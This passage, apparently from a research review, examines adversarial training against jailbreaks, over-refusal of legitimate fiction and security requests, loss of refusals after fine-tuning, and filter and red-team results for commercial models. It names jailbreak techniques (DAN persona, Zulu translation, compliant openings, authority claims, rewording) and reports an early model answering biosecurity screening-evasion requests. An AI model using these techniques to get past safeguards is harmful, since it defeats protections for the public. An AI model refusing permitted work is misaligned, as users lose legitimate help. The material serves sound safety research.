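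A model may still answer a harmless request that its detector flags, because other information could also affect its response. Falcon-Mamba's retrained detector still flagged 21% of a set of difficult harmless requests from another source.

### Who writes prompts that look like jailbreaks?

Attackers use stories, lessons and professional scenarios because many people write them for ordinary reasons. A novelist needs a convincing villain, and a history teacher may ask how a famous fraud worked so that the class can act it out. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) names coursework and security research as common pretexts for jailbreaks. A model that learns to treat these settings as signs of an attack will also refuse requests from real teachers and security staff.

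*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) found that in logs of real story requests, models refused about 23% of explicit prompts and 1.9% of the others. Some of the explicit prompts may have broken the developers' rules, so these refusals are not necessarily all mistakes. Users often sent a refused prompt again, and for the average user this worked about 36% of the time. Fiction writers have also complained that filters blocked violence in historical and fantasy scenes, according to a University of Chicago account of research on more than a thousand Reddit posts.

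Refusal rates also don't show whether training makes the model's answers worse. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) had models play characters ranging from moral heroes to villains, and the portrayals were less faithful for less moral characters. Models often replaced manipulation and deceit with crude aggression. The paper attributes this to safety training, but comparing finished models can't establish the cause.

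Security staff have a particular problem because the description of an authorised test can read just like an attack (*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, 2026). For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of its share, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These figures include vague answers as well as outright refusals. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with making a system more secure.

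Models refused 21.8% of prompts that said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may treat the statement as a jailbreak, since attackers often make false claims of authority. When the researchers reworded refused prompts to remove the statement, the rate fell to 13.7%, a drop of just over a third. Resending a story prompt worked about as often, so part of the improvement may come from the second try.

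The paper's most striking figure is a 50.0% refusal rate for prompts that both claimed authority and contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", but its other rates imply that only about ten prompts did both. The three models date from 2024, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial tuning.

### Training on the jailbreaks that work best

Gupta and colleagues measured how often each jailbreak worked on a model before they trained on it. They had two models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, and did the following for each:

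1. Take 5,000 harmful jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and have the model answer each one 64 times.
2. Have three classifiers label every answer, and count it as harmful if at least two agree.
3. Calculate each prompt's harmful rate.
4. Discard prompts that never worked, which leave nothing to correct, and prompts that always worked, which leave no safe answer to train on.
5. Pair each remaining prompt with one of the model's own safe answers, chosen at random.

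The formula in step 3 is

harmful rate = number of answers labelled harmful ÷ 64

A jailbreak that gets 16 harmful answers out of 64 has a harmful rate of 25%, and the training target comes from the other 48 answers. On the 8B model, 2,607 of the 5,000 jailbreaks never worked and five always did, which left 2,388. On the 3B model, 2,488 were left.

Many of these prompts had barely worked. In the easier half of the 8B model's prompts, 39% had succeeded just once in 64 tries. Gupta and colleagues therefore reported results after training on half of the available prompts. They compared five training sets:

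- **Hard:** the half with the highest harmful rates.
- **Random:** a random half.
- **Control:** the same number of plain harmless requests, each with one of the model's own answers.
- **Hard-mixed:** the hard set, alternating with an equal number of jailbreak-shaped harmless prompts.
- **Random-mixed:** the random set, alternating with the same harmless prompts.

The model wrote four answers to each harmless prompt in the mixed sets, and the researchers used one that wasn't a refusal. The mixed sets are twice as long, so the table has two results for the control, one for each amount of training. "Lookalikes" are harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

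| Training set | 8B: jailbreak success | 8B: lookalikes refused | 8B: plain harmless refused | 3B: jailbreak success | 3B: lookalikes refused | 3B: plain harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
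| Control, longer | 13.6% | 30.5% | 5.5% | 15.7% | 15.2% | 3.9% |
| Hard-mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random-mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Fine-tuning on harmless requests changed refusal rates only a little, so the large increases must come mainly from the jailbreak data. After training on the hard set, the models refused plain harmless requests as well as wrapped ones. The 8B model refused nearly a third of the plain requests, and the 3B model refused more than half.

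When the training set had no harmless examples, choosing the hardest jailbreaks made little difference, because the hardest half and a random half both pushed jailbreak success close to zero. When harmless examples were mixed in, the hardest half gave better protection than the random half but made the model refuse more harmless lookalikes. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half, which includes easier jailbreaks, may teach the model finer distinctions. They conclude that selecting hard prompts shifts the balance towards safety rather than being better overall.

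The protection from mixed training looks weaker on a second collection of jailbreaks, WildGuardMix. The original 8B model gave harmful answers to 3.2% of these jailbreaks, compared with 2.9% after training on the hard-mixed set and 4.4% after training on the random-mixed set, although the paper describes both rates as well below the original. Training on the hard-mixed set also raised the model's refusal rate on the collection's harmless lookalikes from 20.2% to 51.2%. On the 3B model, both mixed sets reduced jailbreak success on WildGuardMix.

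The same three classifiers chose the training examples and judged the final answers, so any errors they share could affect both. The experiment also covers only two models from one family.

WildTeaming got far lower refusal rates from a similar mixture of harmful and harmless examples. It started from a model with no earlier refusal training and used far more data, including ordinary conversations. Gupta and colleagues started from chat models that already refused some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and used about 1,200 examples of each type and no ordinary conversations. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but WildTeaming's results suggest that training on jailbreaks doesn't have to cause a refusal rate of 49%.

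### What the rates mean for a million prompts

The same percentages can have very different consequences depending on how many wrapped prompts are harmful. Suppose users send a million wrapped prompts to Llama 3 8B and 1% of them are harmful, a figure that doesn't come from real traffic. That gives 10,000 harmful prompts and 990,000 harmless ones.

For the hard set, the changes compared with the original model are

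harmful answers prevented = 10,000 × (11.5% − 2.1%) = 940

additional harmless requests refused = 990,000 × (83.8% − 22.4%) ≈ 608,000

| Training set | Harmful answers prevented | Additional harmless requests refused | Refusals per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 940 | 608,000 | 647 |
| Hard-mixed | 640 | 263,000 | 411 |
| Random-mixed | 360 | 75,000 | 209 |

Each further step towards safety adds more refusals of harmless requests per harmful answer prevented than the step before. Moving from the random-mixed set to the hard-mixed set prevents another 280 harmful answers and adds about 670 refusals for each one prevented. Removing the harmless examples as well prevents another 300 and adds about 1,150 refusals for each.

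If half of the wrapped prompts were harmful, a model trained on the hard set would refuse only 6.5 additional harmless requests for each harmful answer prevented. A service that attracts many attackers could therefore reasonably choose different training from a writing tool. The calculation allows each user one attempt, although novelists and attackers can both reword a refused request, and it weights all harmful answers equally.

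### Harmless phrases that trigger refusal

Plain requests contain misleading cues too. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who asks for help creating a fake testimonial video. Refusal training links the whole request to a refusal, including its harmless parts, such as asking for help and creating a video. The paper calls these harmless cues refusal triggers.

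To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely. They then trained a version of Llama 3 8B that someone had modified to stop it refusing. The loss combined harmful and harmless examples:

loss = α × loss on refusals of harmful requests + (1 − α) × loss on answers to harmless requests

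With α at 0.2, the trained model refused 71.4% of the cleaned-up requests, compared with 3.6% before training. Xue and colleagues then had GPT-4o reword these requests in three stages, each further from the original. The refusal rate fell to 70.6%, then 64.3%, then 45.4%. The model was also more likely to refuse harmless requests in another test set if their hidden states resembled those of the triggers.

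Their remedy is to train the model to answer the cleaned-up requests. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The next table gives results for the same Llama model. In every row except the last, lower numbers mean fewer refusals of harmless requests.

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
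| General requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless requests from JailbreakBench | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| School mathematics | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples did far better with about a ninetieth of the data, but they didn't remove the problem. Although the paper's text describes refusals as falling below their original level, its table shows higher refusal rates than before training on all five harmless tests.

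The Alpaca result is surprisingly bad, since few developers would release a model that refused 96% of school mathematics problems. A better-tuned mixture of ordinary data would be a stronger comparison. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by matching phrases, a method that was unreliable in earlier tests.

Even with the matched data, some tradeoff between safety and helpfulness remained. Making the harmless examples less similar to the harmful ones reduced the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests the model answered from 8.0% to 3.5%, but raised its refusals of the general requests from 21.1% to 54.6%. The harmful requests in the table are not disguised by a jailbreak. In a separate experiment on Llama 2, attackers supplied the opening of the answer, and their success rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 47.6% to 25.1% with matched examples and to 18.2% with Alpaca.

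The wording of the refusals in the training data can make a model refuse more harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the stock sentence in each safe response, such as an apology and a statement that the model can't help, from the explanation of why the request is harmful. They fine-tuned base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones, changing only the form of the safe responses.

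When trained on refusals with both the identical opening and the explanation, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 39% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 71% when trained with the explanation alone. Average attack success on four tests that include jailbreaks was about the same, at 21% with both parts and 20% with the explanation alone. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern. Kim and Kim argue that the identical opening encourages the model to react to surface features of the prompt, whereas an explanation has to fit the particular request.

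In a related test, the model answered 80% of safe XSTest prompts when explanations named the harmful act, compared with 66% when they referred only to "such a request". It also answered slightly more harmful requests when the act was named. Moving the stock sentence from the start of the response to the end also reduced refusals of safe prompts, which is a reason to question the fixed one-sentence refusals in some of the earlier experiments.

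### Giving a safe partial answer

A model can also help with part of a request. Asked for a play about a forged doctor's note, it could write the scene without showing the text of the note. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this, under the name safe-completion. The method builds on deliberative alignment, but fine-tuning teaches the model to choose among a full answer, a limited high-level answer, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

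reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1. A usable forgery might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. The scene without the note might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.7. The model therefore gains little by refusing everything, unlike under a reward that counts only harmful answers.

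OpenAI compared safe-completion with refusal training on two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe answers to ambiguous requests and was about as safe on clearly harmful ones. Its safe answers to clearly harmful requests scored, on average, more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It gave slightly more unsafe answers to clearly harmful requests about illegal activity, although its unsafe answers were generally less serious than the other model's.

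GPT-5 showed larger gains over o3, an older model with refusal training. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence for the method. OpenAI drew the prompts from ordinary use rather than selecting jailbreaks, so the results don't show how well partial answers withstand a determined attacker.

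A partial answer can still be harmful. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks and tested 20 models. When models answered an ambiguous request, the judge rated 58% of high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers that turned the request into a safer task. For example, a general account of what makes a forged note convincing could still help a forger, whereas a draft of an honest message to a manager would not.

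The comparison is a good reason not to assume that vague answers are safe. It doesn't prove that vagueness makes an answer more dangerous, because the models chose how to respond and may have given high-level answers to the riskier requests. Small changes in wording also affected whether the models answered safely. Each ambiguous request had five versions, and on average a model answered all five safely for only 53% of the tasks.

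Uppaal and colleagues also asked models what kind of response was appropriate for the ambiguous prompts the models had answered unsafely. GPT-5.4 often recognised that it should limit its answer or refuse, even though it had given unsafe details the first time. Researchers found a similar problem with roleplay jailbreaks, where models can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it, so the problem seems to persist under safe-completion.

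### Who decides whether the trade-off is acceptable?

The developer usually decides how many harmless requests a model refuses, partly by choosing which tests to use. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined two defences with which models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and programming tasks, but which raised the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts by 8 and 16 percentage points. A developer who tested only the ordinary tasks would have missed this increase. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models do so well on the older over-refusal tests that those tests can show little difference between them.

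That paper also shows how hard it can be to trace a refusal to training. Across 7,664 test prompts, a separate filter blocked 794 before they reached Claude Opus 5, and the model refused 790. Of the blocked prompts, 517 came from sets that other researchers had labelled harmless. A user would experience both as refusals, but changing the model's training could affect only the model's own refusals.

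Researchers also make value judgments when they combine safety and helpfulness into one result. Xue and colleagues' overall score weights a percentage point of attack success and a percentage point of over-refusal equally. In the million-prompt example, the first is 100 harmful answers and the second is 9,900 refused harmless requests. Gupta and colleagues say their mixed training sets gave a strictly better balance than the unmixed ones, but more jailbreaks succeeded against the models trained on them. Whether the mixed sets are better depends on how much harm those extra answers could do.

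Three to five reviewers from outside OpenAI compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing the company's safety policy. In the matched comparison, they rated 90% of safe-completion answers safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30% of the time. They also preferred safe-completion when asked which answer better balanced helpfulness against the risk of harm.

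Reviewers who see one pair of answers at a time can't judge how many refusals are acceptable across a whole service, and they aren't harmed by those refusals as a novelist or a security team would be. Those users have few ways to object. According to the University of Chicago account, its researchers found that few generative AI companies clearly explain how to report a problem or appeal a moderation decision.

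## Does the protection last after further training and in deployed models?

Further training for an unrelated purpose can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even if the new data contain nothing harmful. The measured effect is small after a little training and may grow with more. A new version of a commercial model can also refuse less reliably than the previous one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the OpenAI model that rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening when its biology filters were off. OpenAI supplied a corrected version before release.

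### How unrelated training weakens refusals

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on thousands of questions about its staff handbook, each paired with a direct answer. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to those answers, not on how it responds to a request for a forged doctor's note. But the same weights produce both kinds of response, so an update that improves the handbook answers can also make the model more likely to write the note.

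Qi and colleagues found that refusals depend mostly on the first few words of an answer. If so, training on the handbook should disturb them especially easily, because each example teaches the model to start answering straight away.

Anyone who can download a model's weights can also remove its refusals on purpose, so the developer of an open model can't guarantee that any safety training will last.

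### Which datasets do the most damage?

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) looked for dataset features that predict the loss of protection. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four ordinary datasets and, for comparison, on two harmful ones. To keep the amount of learning similar, they stopped each run when the loss reached 1.3.

They then attacked each model with GCG and two other methods that search for strings of tokens. They also sent the models 400 plain requests from HarmBench and 280 ready-made jailbreak prompts. The table gives attack success rates.

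| Training data | Examples | Optimised strings, average of three methods | Plain requests | Ready-made jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 18.8% | 17.0% | 15.0% |
| General instructions | 52,002 | 20.4% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 20.0% | 17.0% | 14.6% |
| Law | 500 | 21.7% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 21.7% | 17.8% | 15.0% |
| First harmful set | 4,948 | 42.5% | 57.0% | 61.8% |
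| Second harmful set | 4,994 | 61.7% | 62.3% | 72.1% |

The ordinary datasets had very little effect. The three search methods each attacked 80 requests, so the rise of 2.9 points after training on law or cybersecurity is seven more successes in 240, which could easily be chance. On the ready-made jailbreaks, the test most relevant to roleplay and fiction, no ordinary dataset changed the number of successful prompts by more than one in 280. In smaller tests on Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon 7B, with one search method, attack success rose by at most 1.2 points.

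Pandey and colleagues measured 13 features of each dataset and calculated each feature's Spearman rank correlation with attack success. Attack success tended to be higher for datasets with longer answers (0.71), more toxic prompts (0.71) and more toxic answers (0.70), and lower for datasets whose answers used a more varied vocabulary (−0.71).

These correlations come largely from the two harmful datasets, which had long, repetitive and relatively toxic answers, so any feature that sets those two apart will appear to predict vulnerability. Among the ordinary datasets, the law answers were shorter and more varied than the general or engineering ones. Based on the correlations, the law model should have been damaged less, but it tied for the highest attack success of the four.

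The reported p-values also make the correlations look more certain than they are. They match a calculation with 18 data points (six datasets times three attacks), but results from three attacks on the same model aren't independent. The paper reports a p-value of less than 0.001 for a correlation of 0.71, but with six data points it would be about 0.11.

A further analysis estimated that 93% of the effect of toxic prompts passed through changes in the model's hidden states during training. It used the same six datasets, so it can't separate the effect of toxicity from the effects of other ways the harmful sets differed. The results are a good reason to screen a dataset for harmful content before fine-tuning, but a weak reason to edit harmless answers for length or vocabulary.

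### Does the training objective matter?

The small effect of ordinary data may partly reflect how little the models were trained. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, varied the length of training from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and four subjects: school mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They also compared six training objectives:

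- **Supervised fine-tuning** on the correct answers.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)**, a common form of preference optimisation.
- **Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO)**, which combines the first two.
- **Fine-tuning with a drift penalty**, which discourages the model's predictions from moving away from the original model's.
- **Conditional fine-tuning**, which puts a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt.
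- **Inoculation prompting**, which adds an explicit request for some bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request and doesn't show it elsewhere.

In the paper's simplified form, the ORPO loss is

loss = −log p(preferred answer) − λ log σ(Δ)

where Δ = log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer), and σ turns Δ into a number between 0 and 1. If the two answers are equally likely, σ(Δ) is 0.5 and −log σ(Δ) is 0.69. If the preferred one is nine times as likely, σ(Δ) is 0.9 and the term falls to 0.11. The researchers set λ to 0.05, so imitating the preferred answer still supplied most of the loss.

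They tested the models on plain harmful requests and on the same requests with five jailbreaks applied: an instruction to open with a compliant phrase, the well-known DAN persona prompt, a simpler roleplay prompt, translation into Zulu, and a request for an encyclopedia article. A trained classifier scored the answers.

After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, attack success rates were similar for all six objectives. According to the paper's text, the rates diverged from about 200,000 tokens, rising fastest after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. On the DAN prompt, the model was most vulnerable after those two and least vulnerable after ORPO. Separate results for plain requests and each wrapper appear only in graphs, so it is hard to tell exactly which prompt style benefits most from longer training.

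After further training on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time on the ORPO model and 9.3% on the inoculated model. The inoculated model solved 73.5% of the mathematics problems and the ORPO model 60.0%, so a developer who wanted a mathematics tutor would probably prefer inoculation.

However, the averages don't match the ranking in the text. The next table gives attack success averaged over wrappers and training lengths, with 95% intervals of ±1.0 to ±1.9 points.

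| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Drift penalty | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |
| Conditional | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| Inoculation | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |

If the rate starts out about the same under all six objectives and then rises fastest under supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning should have the highest average. On mathematics, however, it has the second lowest, and the drift penalty, which the text describes as protective, has the highest. The printed formula for that penalty has a minus sign that would reward drift. This is probably a misprint, but if the code has the same mistake, that could help explain the result. On the other three subjects, the differences are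 too small to support any ranking.

ORPO's advantage on mathematics appears in both the text and the table. It may come partly from the training data, because the researchers used unsafe answers as rejected examples for ORPO and DPO but not for supervised fine-tuning. DPO also had these examples but did worse than ORPO, which suggests that imitating the preferred answer helped too.

Four other models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, showed a broadly similar pattern on mathematics. After 25,000 tokens, attack success depended mostly on the starting model, but by 400,000 tokens the objective had begun to matter more.

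Both studies started with chat models as their developers had released them, and neither trained a model on jailbreak examples before fine-tuning it on something else. It is therefore unclear whether the protection from such training fades faster than ordinary refusals do. A company that fine-tunes a model trained this way should repeat the jailbreak tests afterwards, because the developer's results may no longer apply.

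### How jailbreaks enter a commercial model's training

Developers describe some of their training against jailbreaks in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company used adversarial training to make the model resist jailbreaks about biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks.

OpenAI built its safety training data for biology around misuse scenarios, and the data included examples from real use, synthetic examples and mixtures of the two. Attacker models, including the GPT-Red system from earlier in 2026, wrote jailbreaks for OpenAI's tests, and some attackers also generated training data. OpenAI also worked on cases where earlier models had refused too little or too much.

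OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply stricter limits for some users. If OpenAI's systems assess an account as high-risk, the model can refuse many cybersecurity requests that it would normally answer. Approved security professionals get looser limits. In one test, the model completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under the standard settings and 92% under the settings for approved users. Legitimate security staff can therefore seek approval instead of rewording refused requests, but the deployed model's refusal rate depends on which settings apply.

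### Results for the model alone

OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests without the filters that protect the public product. The static test used a fixed set of prompts from attacker models. The table gives the share of jailbreaks each model refused, so higher numbers are better.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
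| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The rise from 5.8% to 97.3% overstates the improvement, because OpenAI had instructed the attackers to defeat its earlier models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of all possible jailbreaks, and their failures are unrelated. If a test contains only jailbreaks that beat the old model, the old model will refuse none and the new one will refuse 90%, although the two are equally robust. OpenAI warns that the older models' scores don't represent their performance in normal use.

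Comparisons within the GPT-6 family avoid most of this problem, since the attackers didn't target any of the three models. Astra's refusal rate on the high-risk biology jailbreaks was still 23.5 percentage points higher than that of Luna, the smallest and cheapest of the three. OpenAI suspects that some of Luna's refusals come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones, so the real difference in robustness could be larger.

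Half of the prompts in each category came from a new attacker, one that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. The system card reports only combined results for the two halves, but these imply a minimum refusal rate for the new attacker's prompts. Astra failed on 2.7% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks. If all those failures were on the new attacker's prompts, Astra still refused 94.6% of them. The same calculation gives a minimum of 83.0% for cybersecurity. Robustness therefore extended to the new attacker, although its prompts may have resembled those in the training data.

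OpenAI also tested its models against attackers that could adapt over several turns. When an attacker had n attempts, the model passed only if all n failed to get harmful help. Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers, which OpenAI describes as held out and quite different from those used in training. This test is harder than the fixed prompts and gives better evidence that the training generalized.

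The improvement had some drawbacks. In OpenAI's biology tests, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 4.2% for GPT-6 Luna. Safe responses to the most serious biology requests rose from 94.3% for Sol to 99.8% for Astra. On cybersecurity conversations drawn from normal chat use, the average safety score fell slightly, from 0.983 to 0.970, even though the model had become much harder to jailbreak.

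### Results with filters

A filter is a separate system that checks what the user asks or what the model writes. OpenAI filters in two stages for biology and cybersecurity. A fast classifier flags messages on those subjects, and a slower model, trained to reason about the company's rules, decides whether to block the answer. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier reads the answering model's internal activity while that model writes. If harmful content seems likely, the system pauses the answer until a second check finishes.

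Filters help most when they fail on different prompts from the model. On the static test, GPT-6 Astra let through 8.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks. If a filter missed 10% of harmful answers, independently of the model's mistakes, 0.85% of the jailbreaks would get past both. If the filter failed on the same jailbreaks as the model, all 8.5% would get through. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to make shared mistakes less likely.

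The filters also explain how OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 Sol even though the model alone refused so few of the jailbreaks in the static test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it concentrated on filters and other system-level protections for GPT-5.6, then put more work into the model's own refusals for Astra.

Fewer figures are available for complete systems, and they come from different tests than the model-only results, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the filters add. In one of these tests, SecureBio sent biology requests to versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. Astra also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

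Four private testing companies then tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were based on how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocked and how much of the model's ability remained. This result doesn't rule out jailbreaks that work on only a few requests or produce poor answers.

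OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The company estimates that generating the tested model's responses in one part of the testing took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, not counting the computation used by the attackers.

The figure measures OpenAI's effort, and an outside attacker might need more or less. OpenAI's testers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safety rules, which made the search easier. But they were trying to find as many weaknesses as possible, and an attacker may need only one.

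### Retraining on newly discovered jailbreaks

Once developers find a jailbreak, they can add examples of it to the next round of training. This can work very well against a narrow weakness, as it did in the past-tense experiments. Developers can also update a filter or restrict accounts without waiting for a new model.

OpenAI keeps earlier jailbreaks as regression tests to check that problems it has fixed haven't returned. GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, showed no significant deterioration in these tests. Previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks produced no successful exploits on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, and neither did systematic variations on known attacks. The resistance therefore extended at least a little beyond the exact prompts that testers had reported.

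The automated search found new jailbreaks, which shows the limits of this process. OpenAI responded with what it calls mitigations, which could mean new training, changes to the filters or both. It also has a team that investigates reports around the clock after release. A deployed model's protection therefore depends partly on continued maintenance, and a test result describes the system only as it was on the day of the test.

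Some of that maintenance has to be repeated for each model. OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers that read internal activity separately for every model, because the patterns differ. Refusals also need new tests. With the biology filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused requests from SecureBio's screening-evasion test much less readily than earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra.

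SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026 and gave OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on November 6, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. After the correction, the version without filters refused every request in the test. SecureBio tested refusal in one subject rather than resistance to a set of jailbreak wrappers, but the result is still relevant because users have little need for a jailbreak if a model answers the plain request.

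### What outsiders can't check

Nobody outside the company can confirm that an attack was held out from training without seeing the training data. OpenAI describes its multi-turn attackers as quite different from the training attackers, and this may well be right, but readers can't verify it. A low attack success rate on a public benchmark such as HarmBench also means less if the developer trained on the benchmark's requests, and outsiders have no direct way to find out if the training data is secret.

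Outsiders also can't tell how much of an improvement came from adversarial tuning. OpenAI believes that Astra's high refusal rates reflect its robustness training, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in many other ways. The system card doesn't report a direct test, which would compare two copies of the same model, one trained with the jailbreak examples and one without, as WildTeaming did. It also doesn't give the proportion of training data made up of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, and this proportion strongly affected over-refusal in research models.

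Testing can replace some of this missing information if the developer gives testers the right access. SecureBio noticed the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI had supplied a version with the biology filters off. The versions with full safeguards refused the same requests throughout, so someone testing only those would not have found the problem.
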